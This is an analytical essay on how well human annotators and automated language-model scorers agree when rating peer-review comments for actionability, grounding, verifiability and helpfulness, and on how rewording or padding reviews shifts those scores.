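Annotators can disagree about how much detail makes a comment actionable. One reviewer wrote, "The architecture used for the experiments is not clearly explained." Two annotators gave this a high score for actionability and the third gave it a low one. The reviewer implies that the architecture should be explained. An annotator who thinks that is enough to start work would call the action concrete and give the comment a 4, while one who wants to know which part was unclear would call it vague and give the comment a 2.

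Reviewers often refer to part of a paper without naming it, as in "The method is only tested on two datasets". Annotators have to guess whether the authors could tell which part is meant, so two annotators who agree that the problem is clear can still give the comment a 3 and a 5.

Annotators can disagree about whether a statement is a fact or a claim. If a reviewer writes that a method's improvement is marginal on many datasets, the guidelines treat this as an unsupported claim, but a reader could take it as a plain description of the results table. Even clear rules didn't always help. The guidelines count suggestions as claims, yet most of the annotators found no claim in one NeurIPS reviewer's suggestion that the authors also analyse the quality of the solutions their algorithm settles on.

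Disagreements about how much each strength counts towards helpfulness were mild. In 80% of the cases, the three scores were adjacent, such as 2, 3 and 4.

### Other labelled collections

Training and guidelines both seem to matter. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Analysis of Substantiation in Scientific Peer Reviews*, had people mark every claim in a review and the passage that supports it. In a pilot with 14 annotators who had two hours of training, alpha was 0.367. It rose to 0.657 when three of the authors annotated reviews using improved guidelines. Guo and colleagues conclude that a few experts are better than many non-experts for this kind of task. But the reviews and guidelines also differed between the two rounds, so we can't tell how much expertise contributed. The main remaining confusion was between claims and evidence, similar to the confusion between claims and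 facts in RevUtil.

Guo and colleagues used a version of alpha for marked passages, where annotators can also disagree about where a passage starts and ends. The score can change a lot depending on how strictly the measure treats those boundaries. In *Argument Mining Driven Analysis of Peer-Reviews* (2020), one set of labels has an alpha of 0.861 when only the type of passage counts and 0.568 when the length of the overlap also counts.

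*LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence on how guidelines affect agreement. "Lazy thinking" means dismissing a paper with a quick rule of thumb, for example by calling its results unsurprising. Two PhD students sorted review passages into types of lazy thinking. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.31 with a conference's existing guidelines, 0.38 with fuller definitions and 0.52 with an example of each type. New annotators who had not helped write the guidelines then labelled the same passages and got 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48. Practice may explain some of the increase, since both groups went through the rounds in order. But both groups improved by similar amounts, which suggests that unclear instructions had caused much of the early disagreement.

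Annotators made simpler judgments for two other collections. *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 review comments paired with the authors' rebuttals, and also uses it to test models trained to write reviews. Annotators kept or discarded each pair based on whether the rebuttal answered the comment with a concrete revision. In *ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026), five people separated comments that check a paper's claims or methods ("assessment") from comments that judge the value of its contribution ("calibration").

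| Collection | Task | Annotators | Size | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevUtil, Sadallah and colleagues | Four scores from 1 to 5 | Two recruits and an author | 1,430 comments | Weighted kappa 0.435 to 0.614 |
| ReAct, Choudhary and colleagues | Actionable or not; one of seven types | Five crowd workers per sentence | 1,250 sentences | Fleiss' kappa 0.49 and 0.53 |
| SubstanReview, Guo and colleagues | Mark claims and their evidence | Three authors | 550 reviews, 55 labelled by all three | Alpha 0.657 |
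| LazyReview, Purkayastha and colleagues | One of 18 classes | Two PhD students; a third person settles disputes | 500 passages, with agreement measured on sets of 50 | Cohen's kappa 0.52 in the last round |
| ActReview-Bench, Ma and colleagues | Keep or discard a comment and its rebuttal | Two per pair; a third person settles disputes | 2,000 candidates, 1,000 kept | Cohen's kappa 0.84 |
| ReviewMap, Na and Kim | Assessment, calibration or neither | One author and four graduate students | 470 comments | Fleiss' kappa 0.551; raw agreement 88.1% |
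| *Nature*-family study, Kim and colleagues | Correctness, significance and evidence | 45 scientists | 2,960 criticisms, 908 rated twice | Cohen's kappa 0.28, 0.31 and 0.12; AC1 0.82, 0.44 and 0.86 |

The agreement scores in the last column aren't a fair way to rank these datasets, because the annotators did different tasks. ActReview-Bench has the highest kappa, but its annotators made a single yes-or-no decision and had to discard borderline cases unless a third person found the revision specific enough. RevUtil's annotators had to make finer distinctions, such as whether a comment deserved a 3 or a 4.

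Merging labels can turn weak agreement into perfect agreement. Ann and Ben gave the same score to one of the five comments. If scores of 4 and 5 count as "actionable" and lower scores as "not actionable", they agree on all five, and their kappa is 1. The same effect appears in real data. When Ma and colleagues had three people sort criticisms by topic, Fleiss' kappa was 0.79 for 17 narrow categories and 0.88 for the seven broad ones that contain them. Purkayastha and colleagues got a kappa of 0.82 when they asked only whether a passage showed lazy thinking, compared with 0.31 for naming the type in the first round.

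Having fewer labels to choose from doesn't guarantee better agreement, though. In ReAct, crowd workers agreed slightly more when choosing among seven sentence types than when deciding whether a sentence was actionable or not. Recognising that a sentence is a question is easier than deciding whether someone should act on it.

Filtering can also happen before anyone calculates agreement. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, the scientists rated a criticism's significance only if it counted as correct, and its evidence only if it also counted as at least marginally significant. This reduced the number of criticisms from 908 to 583, so the agreement about evidence covers only criticisms that had passed both tests.

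### Is disagreement noise?

If disagreement is just noise, such as slips, tiredness or unclear instructions, then each comment has a right score, and more annotators or better guidelines will bring the labels closer to it. The LazyReview results suggest that some disagreement is of this kind.

Other disagreement comes from missing information. A paper's authors know whether "the method is only tested on two datasets" refers to one table or could refer to several. RevUtil's annotators didn't know this because they worked without the paper. There is a right answer here too, but asking more people who haven't seen the paper won't reveal it.

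Annotators sometimes score a comment differently because they have different authors in mind, and both can be right. "Please add gradient-boosted trees" is a concrete instruction to someone who uses them every week, but an energy economist who has never trained one may not know where to begin. One annotator may therefore give the comment a 5 and another a 3.

One way to tell noise from a stable difference is to have people label the same comments again. If they contradict their own earlier labels as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is mostly noise. Na and Kim applied this test to three language models, running each three times and asking, among other things, whether a reviewer had given grounds for a value judgment. On that question, runs of the same model agreed more than runs of different models, which suggests that each model had its own consistent threshold.

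RevUtil's annotator Y looks like a human example of a labeler who consistently applies a different definition, in this case of what counts as a claim. Y and Z differed sharply only on that question. On the scores for verifiability, grounding and helpfulness, their agreement was the highest of any pair or very close to it, so Y was not careless.

This matters for any dataset that gives each comment one "true" label. If disagreement is noise, averaging works well. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, uses the agreement between single ratings to estimate the reliability of an average of three. If we treat weighted kappa as a correlation, which is roughly right, the 0.435 for grounding and specificity becomes about 0.70 for the average of three annotators, and the 0.614 for actionability becomes about 0.83. But if readers really differ, the average describes a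 typical reader, who may not be the one who has to revise the paper. A comment scored 5, 5 and 1 for actionability has a majority score of 5, even though one of the three annotators couldn't see what to do with it.

Datasets also differ in how they produce their "true" labels. In SubstanReview, 495 of the 550 reviews have labels from only one person. For 18 sentences in ReAct, Choudhary and colleagues chose a type that had not won the crowd's vote. Na and Kim are more cautious and call their majority labels a reference for comparison, not an error-free standard. All five of their annotators agreed on 352 of the 470 comments. On 102 of the other 118, they disagreed only about whether the comment was assessment or calibration, so users can identify most of the uncertain comments and treat them separately.

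RevUtil's users can do something similar, because the download includes each annotator's scores as well as the majority score. They can compare an automated scorer with each annotator and check whether it does worst on the comments that people also found hard. On grounding and specificity, a scorer that reaches a weighted kappa of about 0.435 with the individual annotators agrees with them as well as they agree with each other.

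## How closely do automated scorers match human ratings?

The best-documented scorer is a small language model that Sadallah and colleagues trained for RevUtil. On grounding and specificity, it agrees with individual annotators more than they agree with one another (average weighted kappa of 0.526 versus 0.435). On the other three scales, it agrees with them less than they do with one another. It learned from GPT-4o's ratings rather than people's, which explains some of its mistakes.

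### Training a small model on GPT-4o's labels

Sadallah and colleagues considered 1,430 human-rated comments too few for training. They kept these for testing and had GPT-4o label 10,000 comments from the same collection of reviews.

GPT-4o scored each new comment using the definition of one property and 25 worked examples, five per score. These came from a set prepared beforehand, which had ten comments for each score on each scale and a rationale for every score. GPT-4o wrote a rationale before giving its own score. For verifiability, it first decided whether the comment made a claim, as the annotators did. The prompt also instructed it to ignore length when scoring and, in borderline cases, to consider whether the comment would help the authors improve their draft.

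The team then fine-tuned several open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. This matters because unpublished papers are confidential, and some venues forbid reviewers to upload them to services that might not keep them private. The team trained the models on 9,000 of the labelled comments and tested them on the other 1,000. The best was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, which gives all four scores at once and needed only two hours of training. Performance levelled off after about 5,000 examples, so more labels from GPT-4o would probably not have helped much.

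### Comparing the scorers with people

The table shows each model's weighted kappa with each annotator, averaged over the three annotators. "Zero-shot" means the model got the definitions but no worked examples.

| Scorer | Actionability | Grounding and specificity | Verifiability | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.397 | 0.517 | 0.150 | 0.396 | 0.365 |
| Prometheus-2-7B, zero-shot | 0.075 | 0.115 | 0.174 | 0.199 | 0.141 |
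| Selene-1-Mini-8B, zero-shot | 0.187 | 0.197 | 0.281 | 0.291 | 0.239 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zero-shot | 0.311 | 0.271 | 0.177 | 0.247 | 0.252 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.350 | 0.474 | 0.465 |
| Human annotators with each other | 0.614 | 0.435 | 0.495 | 0.511 | 0.514 |

These 2025 results are for models that were already about a year old, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. Prometheus and Selene are general-purpose judges trained to score many kinds of text against a rubric, but Selene did slightly worse than the ordinary Llama model of the same size, and Prometheus did much worse.

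Most of the fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-4o comes from running GPT-4o without examples. When GPT-4o had its 25 examples, the fine-tuned model was only slightly ahead on comments where at least two annotators had agreed. Its kappas were 0.550 to GPT-4o's 0.544 for actionability, 0.563 to 0.517 for grounding and specificity, 0.389 to 0.368 for verifiability, and 0.554 to 0.544 for helpfulness. This makes the small model useful if confidentiality rules out GPT-4o, its teacher model.

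The fine-tuned model also inherited GPT-4o's weakness in scoring verifiability. Its kappa on that scale is 0.642 against GPT-4o's labels but only 0.350 against human labels. Two larger open models matched human labels much better without fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 0.459 and Gemma-3-27B reached 0.466, close to the 0.495 between human raters.

Much of the remaining gap exists because GPT-4o scores more strictly than the human annotators. Where the annotators had a majority score, it was 5 on 61% of comments for actionability and 46% for helpfulness. GPT-4o scored 10,000 comments and gave a 5 to only 20% for actionability and 8% for helpfulness. The two sets contain different comments, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

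Weighted kappa penalises a strict scorer. Spearman correlation doesn't, and it gives a more flattering picture of the fine-tuned model:

| Property | Kappa, model with people | Kappa, people with each other | Spearman, model with people | Spearman, people with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 0.510 | 0.614 | 0.556 | 0.598 |
| Grounding and specificity | 0.526 | 0.435 | 0.524 | 0.418 |
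| Verifiability | 0.350 | 0.495 | 0.519 | 0.479 |
| Helpfulness | 0.474 | 0.511 | 0.518 | 0.478 |

The model ranks comments about as well as another annotator would, even for verifiability. An editor could therefore use it to find the weakest comments in a review, but would need some human ratings to choose a cutoff for flagging comments.

### Why a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

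The model matches the annotators on grounding better than they match one another, which can happen whenever people's ratings are noisy. Suppose each annotator's score is a view that all three share plus some personal noise. The difference between two annotators' scores then includes noise from both, while the difference between an annotator's score and that of a scorer with no noise of its own includes only the annotator's.

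We can estimate this roughly by treating weighted kappa as a correlation and assuming that the correlation between two annotators is the product of their correlations with the shared view. If that product is 0.435, each annotator correlates at about √0.435 = 0.66 with the shared view. A scorer that reproduced the shared view perfectly would also get 0.66 with each annotator, so the fine-tuned model's 0.526 can exceed the agreement between annotators and still be well below the maximum. The model's correlation with the shared view would be 0.526/0.66, or about 0.80, which is better than a single annotator's and about as good as that of two annotators' averaged ratings. For actionability, the same calculation puts the model below a single annotator, at 0.65 versus 0.78.

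The fine-tuned model and the annotators have some connection beyond their shared view, contrary to what the noise explanation assumes. Members of the team wrote the worked examples that GPT-4o learned from, and the paper's main author was one of the three annotators. The fine-tuned model's agreement with the three on grounding is also uneven, at 0.454, 0.499 and 0.625. Zero-shot GPT-4o, which saw no worked examples, was more even, at 0.514, 0.496 and 0.540. The fine-tuned model is therefore closer to one annotator and further from another than zero-shot GPT-4o is, as we would expect if the examples reflected one person's reading of the rubric. Sadallah and colleagues identify the annotators only by letter, so it isn't clear whether the closest one is the main author.

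This can't be the whole explanation, since zero-shot GPT-4o already averaged 0.517. I would attribute most of the effect to noise. But even perfect agreement with the annotators' shared view wouldn't show that the model can predict whether authors can find the right part of their paper. The annotators were guessing at that from the comment alone, and if all three gave too much credit for mentioning a table number, a model that did the same would score highly.

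### Questions and comments about the whole paper

Averages also hide mistakes that go mostly in one direction. Sadallah and colleagues read 40 comments, ten per property, on which GPT-4o's score differed from the majority human score by more than two points.

For actionability, GPT-4o gave the lower score in 90% of these cases, usually because it treated a question as too vague to act on. One ICLR reviewer noted that Figure 8 showed images at focusing distances of 1 m and 5 m, both in the training data, and asked whether the method worked at other distances. The authors can answer by running the method at 3 m. The human majority gave the comment a 5, but GPT-4o gave it a 2 because the reviewer offered no specific guidance on how to address the issue. Under the rubric, a question like this counts as an explicit action.

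GPT-4o underrated the grounding of comments about the writing or formatting of the whole paper. If a reviewer complains that the notation changes from section to section, there is no single passage to name, but the authors know what the comment refers to. The rubric counts such a comment as fully grounded, but GPT-4o tended to rate its grounding as weak or missing.

Automated scorers usually went wrong on verifiability when deciding whether a comment made a claim. One reviewer called the explanation in lines 243–245 "very unclear", which is a judgment, but GPT-4o's rationale for its label was that the comment contained no opinions or judgments. Sadallah and colleagues rated the correctness of 25 GPT-4o rationales for each property, and those for verifiability averaged only 3.64 out of 5, so a fluent rationale is weak evidence that the score is right.

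The fine-tuned model learned from labels with these biases, so it probably has them too. A reviewer who tends to phrase concerns as questions could then get a lower average score than one who phrases the same concerns as instructions.

### Does it help to show the scorer the paper?

The scorer reads only the comment. REVAS, a free tool that the university MBZUAI runs with a lab at TU Darmstadt to help reviewers improve their drafts, also reads only the comment unless the reviewer attaches the paper.

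To test whether this matters, Sadallah and colleagues had GPT-4o score 100 comments twice, once with only the comment and once with the full text of the paper as well:

| Property | Kappa, comment only | Kappa, with the paper | Two scores within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 0.357 | 0.245 | 82% |
| Grounding and specificity | 0.512 | 0.483 | 93% |
| Verifiability | 0.160 | 0.230 | 89% |
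| Helpfulness | 0.318 | 0.224 | 93% |

Agreement with human ratings fell on every aspect except verifiability. Sadallah and colleagues suggest that the long text distracted the model, which is plausible for GPT-4o. However, the annotators hadn't seen the paper. If GPT-4o reads the Table 9 comment about the forecasting paper, finds that there is no Table 9, and lowers the comment's grounding score from 5 to 1, its score becomes more accurate but agrees less with annotators who gave the comment a 5. The experiment can't distinguish such corrections from distraction without ratings from people who had read the paper.

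The last column shows that the paper seldom changed a score by much, although "within one point" also covers a drop from 5 to 4.

### Scorers from 2026

*Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) introduces SciRM, a 7-billion-parameter scorer trained partly on RevUtil. Its reinforcement learning gave the highest reward when the model's score exactly matched the label. SciRM reads the rubric and some worked examples each time it scores a comment, so users can change the rubric without retraining the model.

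On the RevUtil tasks, Şahinuç and colleagues report accuracy (the share of exact matches) of 0.71 for SciRM, 0.60 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.59 for GPT-5.2. Selene and Prometheus again scored lower, at 0.50 and 0.45. GPT-5.2 is almost a year newer than o3-mini but did no better, so a stronger general model doesn't automatically match RevUtil's labels more closely. SciRM has an advantage because it was trained on thousands of labels from the same source. It may have learned how strictly RevUtil's labellers use the scale, which GPT-5.2 has to infer from a few examples.

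These figures aren't comparable to the kappas above. Accuracy counts small and large errors equally, and the average includes the easier yes-or-no question of whether a comment makes a claim. A program can also have high accuracy without distinguishing between comments. Giving every comment a 5 for grounding and specificity would match 72% of RevUtil's human majority scores, but the kappa would be 0.

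Şahinuç and colleagues tested whether SciRM had learned more than the labels by training a version without any ratings for actionability or grounding. That version still beat GPT-5.2 on actionability, though not on grounding. The actionability result is not as impressive as it seems, because the version was trained on helpfulness, which has a correlation of 0.82 with actionability in RevUtil's human ratings.

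*AppliedScientist* (2026) reports much higher agreement for its own judge of AI-written reviews: a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with human annotation, 92% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.81. But this judge's task is different, since one of its criteria is whether an AI review covers the points that human reviewers raised. Checking that leaves less room for opinion than choosing between a 3 and a 4 for helpfulness.

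*ProReviewer* averages the scores of RevUtil's fine-tuned model with those of two newer models, GPT-5.4 nano and DeepSeek-V4 flash, to reduce the bias of any single judge. RevUtil's model was trained on GPT-4o's labels, not on human annotations as *ProReviewer* states, so the average reflects only language models' judgments. Averaging cancels errors the three models make independently, but not a bias they share, such as giving questions lower scores. In the paper's human evaluation, people preferred its AI reviewer to every other system on three of four properties.

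### Human reviews compared with GPT-4's

Sadallah and colleagues used their fine-tuned model to compare one human review with one GPT-4 review for each of 20 papers. The first author then rated the same comments by hand.

| Property | Model: human reviews | Model: GPT-4 reviews | Person: human reviews | Person: GPT-4 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 2.34 | 1.89 | 3.15 | 2.91 |
| Grounding and specificity | 2.92 | 2.43 | 3.28 | 2.91 |
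| Verifiability | 2.14 | 1.66 | 3.30 | 2.94 |
| Helpfulness | 2.81 | 2.96 | 3.16 | 2.98 |

The model rated the human reviews significantly better on the first three properties, with no significant difference in helpfulness. The person rated the human reviews better on all four, but none of those differences was significant (p = 0.12 to 0.45).

The gaps in the model's scores were statistically significant partly because they were larger and partly because the scores varied less, especially for GPT-4's comments. If the model just avoids the ends of the scale, this narrow spread makes its average scores look more precise than they are. The test also treated the 142 comments as independent, although they came from only 40 reviews. I think this is weak evidence that human comments were somewhat better than GPT-4's, and no evidence about current AI reviewers.

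The human reviews contained 95 comments, about twice as many as GPT-4's 47, a difference the averages don't reflect.

### Human reviews compared with five AI systems

Phan and colleagues ran a larger comparison for PRISM, with five AI reviewing systems and 600 papers from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. Constructiveness is the average of their five comment scales, and depth measures how well a review supports its points.

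| Reviewer | Constructiveness | Depth | Share of critical flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.556 | 0.493 | 0.311 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.530 | 0.483 | 0.223 |
| DeepReview | 0.636 | 0.481 | 0.349 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.586 | 0.363 | 0.644 |
| SEA | 0.491 | 0.397 | 0.197 |
| TreeReview | 0.495 | 0.339 | 0.245 |

According to the paper's introduction, all five systems trail human reviewers on constructiveness, but in its results DeepReview and Reviewer2 score higher than the humans. DeepReview leads by 0.8 points out of 10, and 0.35 of that comes from the scale for proposing solutions. Human reviewers averaged only 0.43 out of 2 on that scale, but 1.73 out of 2 for specificity. They pointed to concrete elements of the papers they reviewed but usually didn't propose fixes.

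All these scores come from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Phan and colleagues had 15 experienced researchers re-score material from 25 of the papers, and the judge's kappa with them ranged from 0.122 to 0.492 across the five constructiveness scales. Phan and colleagues find it reassuring that the judge and the researchers were within one point of each other at least 87% of the time. But the scales run only from 0 to 2, so two raters who picked scores at random would be within one point 78% of the time. With agreement this uneven, I wouldn't read much into the small differences in constructiveness, such as that between CycleReviewer and people.

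Reviewer2's lead on critical flaws is much larger. The judge compiled the list of flaws by pooling the criticisms from human and AI reviews and discarding those it found invalid after consulting the paper. A system that raises many points does well on this measure, as long as the judge accepts them. Although Reviewer2 was the best at finding problems, it averaged only 0.25 out of 2 for suggesting solutions.

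Phan and colleagues also compared the scores of accepted and rejected papers. Human reviewers found more of the flaws in rejected papers, while the AI systems' scores hardly differed between the two groups. Phan and colleagues call this the strongest evidence that AI reviewers still fall short. However, the people who decided which papers to accept had read the human reviews, which gave those reviews an advantage in predicting the decisions.

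### Has review quality declined?

Kuznetsov and colleagues used RevUtil's fine-tuned model to look for a decline in review quality at ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several language-processing conferences. They sampled 1,000 reviews per venue and year where that many existed. The model supplied the actionability and grounding scores, two of the six numbers in their overall score.

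The median showed no consistent decline at any of the three venues. The few clear changes were increases, at ICLR in 2021 and 2025 and at NeurIPS in 2025, and these may be too small to matter in practice. The worst tenth of reviews didn't get steadily worse either.

On a sample of 100 reviews, the overall score had a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings from another team's dataset, and between 0.5 and 0.8 with new ratings by three researchers. This supports the formula as a whole, which also counts things like length and requests, but it doesn't validate the model's two scores separately.

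A strict scorer does less harm when measuring a trend than when flagging individual comments. If its scores are always a point too low, the trend is unchanged. The trend would be distorted only if reviewers' habits changed in a way that interacts with the scorer's biases. For example, if a new review form encouraged people to ask more questions, actionability scores could fall even though the comments were just as useful.

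Missing reviews are harder to correct for. ICLR publishes all its reviews, but NeurIPS publishes those of rejected papers only if the authors agree, and ACL Rolling Review needs the consent of both authors and reviewers. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore treat the scores for NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review as upper bounds. The study's data for these two venues starts in 2021 or later, so it would not show an earlier decline.

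Researchers could be right to feel that they see more bad reviews than they used to, even if the share of bad reviews hasn't changed. If one in ten reviews is bad, a conference that grows from 20,000 reviews to 80,000 goes from 2,000 bad reviews to 8,000.

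## Do scores change when only the wording or length changes?

Many reviewers now write their own criticisms and ask a language model to polish the text. If a metric gives polished text higher scores, the average score at a conference can rise even though authors receive the same criticisms. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 automated metrics by scoring human reviews before and after language models reworded them. Scores shifted significantly on 23 of the 29.

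### How the rewriting study worked

The rewrites come from the dataset in *PeerPrism* (Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026), which collected 674 human reviews of 160 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2024. Six language models rewrote each review, producing 4,044 rewrites. The models received only the review, not the paper, with instructions to change the style without adding information.

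Amirshahi and colleagues took their metrics from four earlier projects: RottenReviews, ReviewEval, ScholarPeer and Remor, the AI reviewer whose reward includes actionable suggestions. They left out style metrics such as readability. They used GPT-5-mini to score with each project's original prompts, then repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a check.

For each metric, they subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's and ran two tests on the differences:

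- A paired test for a shift (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) ranks the differences by size and checks whether gains outweigh losses. If rewording has no systematic effect, the two should roughly balance.
- An equivalence test asks whether the average shift is small enough to ignore. It starts by assuming that the shift is at least as large as a chosen tolerance, up or down, and checks whether the data rule that out.

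The second test, for equivalence, is needed because the first can miss a real shift if the data are too noisy. A metric counts as robust only if it passes the equivalence test. With 29 metrics, a few would pass the usual p < 0.05 threshold by chance, so both tests used 0.05/29, or about 0.0017.

Twenty-three metrics shifted, and the other six were robust. Here are eight of the 29:

| Metric | Scale | Average shift | Tolerance | Result |
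|---|---|---|---|---|
| RottenReviews, actionability | 0 to 5 | +0.291 | 0.062 | Shifted |
| RottenReviews, comprehensiveness | 0 to 5 | +0.383 | 0.061 | Shifted |
| RottenReviews, relevance to the paper | 0 to 5 | +0.012 | 0.012 | Shifted |
| ReviewEval, actionability | 0 to 1 | +0.001 | 0.012 | Robust |
| ReviewEval, number of insights | No maximum | −0.356 | 0.915 | Robust |
| ReviewEval, overall depth | 0 to 1 | +0.058 | 0.030 | Shifted |
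| Remor, suggestions and solutions | 0 to 1 | +0.028 | 0.027 | Shifted |
| ScholarPeer, analytical depth | 1 to 10 | −1.192 | 0.156 | Shifted |

After rewording, all eight RottenReviews scores rose and all five ScholarPeer scores fell. ScholarPeer's judge compares each review with a human-written one, and Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that rewording changes how a review relates to that reference. A reviewer who polishes a review with AI would therefore look better on RottenReviews' metrics and worse on ScholarPeer's.

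Shifts of this size could change the result of a comparison between human and AI reviewers. *ReviewEval* (Kirtani, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reported a depth score of 0.63 for human experts and 0.68 for MARG, an AI reviewing system, running on GPT-4o. The gap is about 0.057, and rewording human reviews raised the same score by 0.058. The two studies used different papers and judges, so the match is partly a coincidence, but a gap that small could easily come from wording.

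The second judge gave the same classification as GPT-5-mini for 24 of the 29 metrics. However, three of the five disagreements are about metrics that were robust with GPT-5-mini, which leaves three that were robust with both judges, all from ReviewEval.

Both judges also belong to the same model families as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were among the six models that wrote the rewrites. Language models sometimes favour text like their own. If that explains part of the rise on RottenReviews, scores would rise less for a review polished by a human editor.

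Most of the team behind *Reliable Evaluation of AI Assisted Peer Review* (Arabzadeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues) works for Reviewerly, a company that makes tools for assessing reviews. They have a commercial interest, but none of the metrics in the company's own benchmark, RottenReviews, passed.

### Two scores called actionability

RottenReviews and ReviewEval both have a score for actionability. Rewording raised the first by almost 6% of its scale and the second by 0.1%.

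*RottenReviews* (Ebrahimi, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a paper's title and abstract, one review, and short definitions of 13 properties. It defines actionability as how helpful the review is in suggesting clear next steps. The judge rates the whole review on all 13 properties in a single answer.

Kirtani and colleagues build their score from smaller judgments:

1. A language model lists the review's insights, which can be criticisms, feedback on methods or suggestions.
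2. It gives each insight a 0 or 1 for being specific, for being feasible, and for explaining how to carry it out.
3. An insight counts as actionable if it has at least one 1.
4. The score is the share of insights that count as actionable. A review with eight insights, six of them actionable, gets 0.75.

When a judge rates a whole review at once, its general impression can affect every score. The RottenReviews results fit this explanation, since rewording raised comprehensiveness, objectivity, fairness, constructiveness and actionability by similar amounts, between 0.29 and 0.38. The rise in comprehensiveness fits especially well, because the model that did the rewording hadn't seen the paper and wasn't allowed to add information, so it couldn't have covered more of the paper. ReviewEval's yes-or-no questions about single insights leave less room for a general impression to affect the answers.

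Amirshahi and colleagues similarly conclude that metrics tied to concrete content are more stable than broad ones, but their results only partly support this. Remor's seven metrics cover concrete features such as examples, suggestions and praise, yet scores on four of them shifted.

ReviewEval's score may also be stable because it is coarse. The comment about the forecasting paper, "The number of baselines is small," isn't specific and doesn't explain what to do, but adding baselines is feasible, so it would probably get one mark and count as actionable. The Table 2 comment would get all three marks and count the same. Rewriting the first comment as the second wouldn't change the score, although a measure of actionability should detect that difference.

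A metric that gave every review 0.75 would be unaffected by changes in wording or length, but it would be useless because it would also ignore content. To show that ReviewEval's score does depend on content, someone would also need to delete some, such as the names of the missing baselines, and check that the score falls.

### Noisy metrics have wider tolerances

Amirshahi and colleagues had no outside standard for how large a shift matters in practice, so they followed a common convention and set each metric's tolerance at 0.2 standard deviations of its own score changes. This makes metrics with different scales comparable, but it also allows a metric with more variable score changes to shift further and still pass.

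RottenReviews' relevance score rose by only 0.012 on a five-point scale, too little to notice, but it failed the robustness test because its changes were so consistent that the tolerance was also 0.012. ReviewEval's count of insights fell by 0.356 per review but passed easily because its tolerance was almost one whole insight. An earlier draft of *Judging a Review by its Cover* reported the same average shift for relevance but a tolerance of 0.026, so relevance passed and the draft counted seven robust metrics instead of six.

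The tests also measure only average changes. The change in ReviewEval's count had a standard deviation of about 4.6 insights, so a single review could easily gain or lose several after rewording. These gains and losses mostly cancel across hundreds of reviews, so the count can be used to compare two conferences but not to judge one reviewer. Some of the variation may come from the judge giving different answers to the same text, which could be measured by scoring each original twice. ReviewEval's actionability score is steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.058, so it changes little even for single reviews.

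The contrast between the two actionability scores holds despite these problems. RottenReviews' score moved by almost five times its tolerance, and by about two and a half times the wider tolerance in the draft. RottenReviews' scores are averages over all the reviews of a paper, while ReviewEval's come from one review per paper. Averaging reduces noise and so narrows the tolerance, but it doesn't cause a shift in the score.

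### Did the rewrites keep the meaning?

The argument depends on the rewrites having the same content as the originals. Three computer science graduate students checked 50 of the 4,044 pairs, with two students per pair. Their average ratings for faithfulness were 4.28, 4.96 and 4.28 out of 5. They also judged whether the two versions would give an author essentially equivalent feedback. The published percentages imply that both students said yes for 45 pairs and no for one, and that they disagreed on four.

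Fifty pairs is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out lost or added content as the main cause of the largest shifts. If one rewrite in ten changed the content and these alone caused the rise in RottenReviews' actionability score, each would have had to gain about 2.9 points on a five-point scale. For a small shift, such as the 0.018 rise in Remor's score for examples, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.18 per changed rewrite on a scale from 0 to 1, which is quite possible.

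Small changes across many rewrites are harder to rule out. A model told to improve a comment's style may turn a hint into a request or a long paragraph into a list. A student could fairly call the two versions equivalent, but the paper's authors might find the rewrite easier to use.

If rewording makes a review's criticisms more explicit, a higher actionability score is arguably correct. RevUtil's rubric deliberately gives an extra point for stating an action that the authors could otherwise infer. Comprehensiveness and objectivity scores, however, shouldn't depend on how easy a request is to find.

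Researchers could test this for actionability by giving authors either the original or the rewritten review and comparing the changes they make. If the rewrites led to more or quicker revisions, the higher scores would reflect a real benefit.

### People give padded reviews higher scores

Human ratings are the usual check on automated scorers, but people may also respond to a review's form, such as its length. Ebrahimi and colleagues had 18 researchers rate 753 reviews and compared the ratings with simple text features using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two measures put the reviews in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. Word count had a tau of 0.51 with the researchers' ratings of overall quality and 0.39 with their ratings of actionability. GPT-4o's ratings of overall quality matched the researchers' less closely than word count did, with a tau of about 0.38.

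People may have good reasons to prefer longer reviews, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. In reviews from the journal platform F1000Research, longer reviews also referred to specific sections more often (tau of 0.54). To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers have to add words that contribute nothing.

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, tested the effect of length in a randomised experiment at NeurIPS 2022. They chose ten reviews of ten papers and padded each one by hand. They copied in the paper's abstract, repeated the summary in other boxes of the review form, turned the form's headings into opening sentences and wrote out the answers to its multiple-choice questions. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

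The evaluators were 458 volunteers who had served as reviewers or meta-reviewers at the conference but hadn't handled the paper they were given. Each received the paper and either the original review or the padded version, chosen at random, and didn't know that the experiment was about length. Each version of each review received about 23 ratings.

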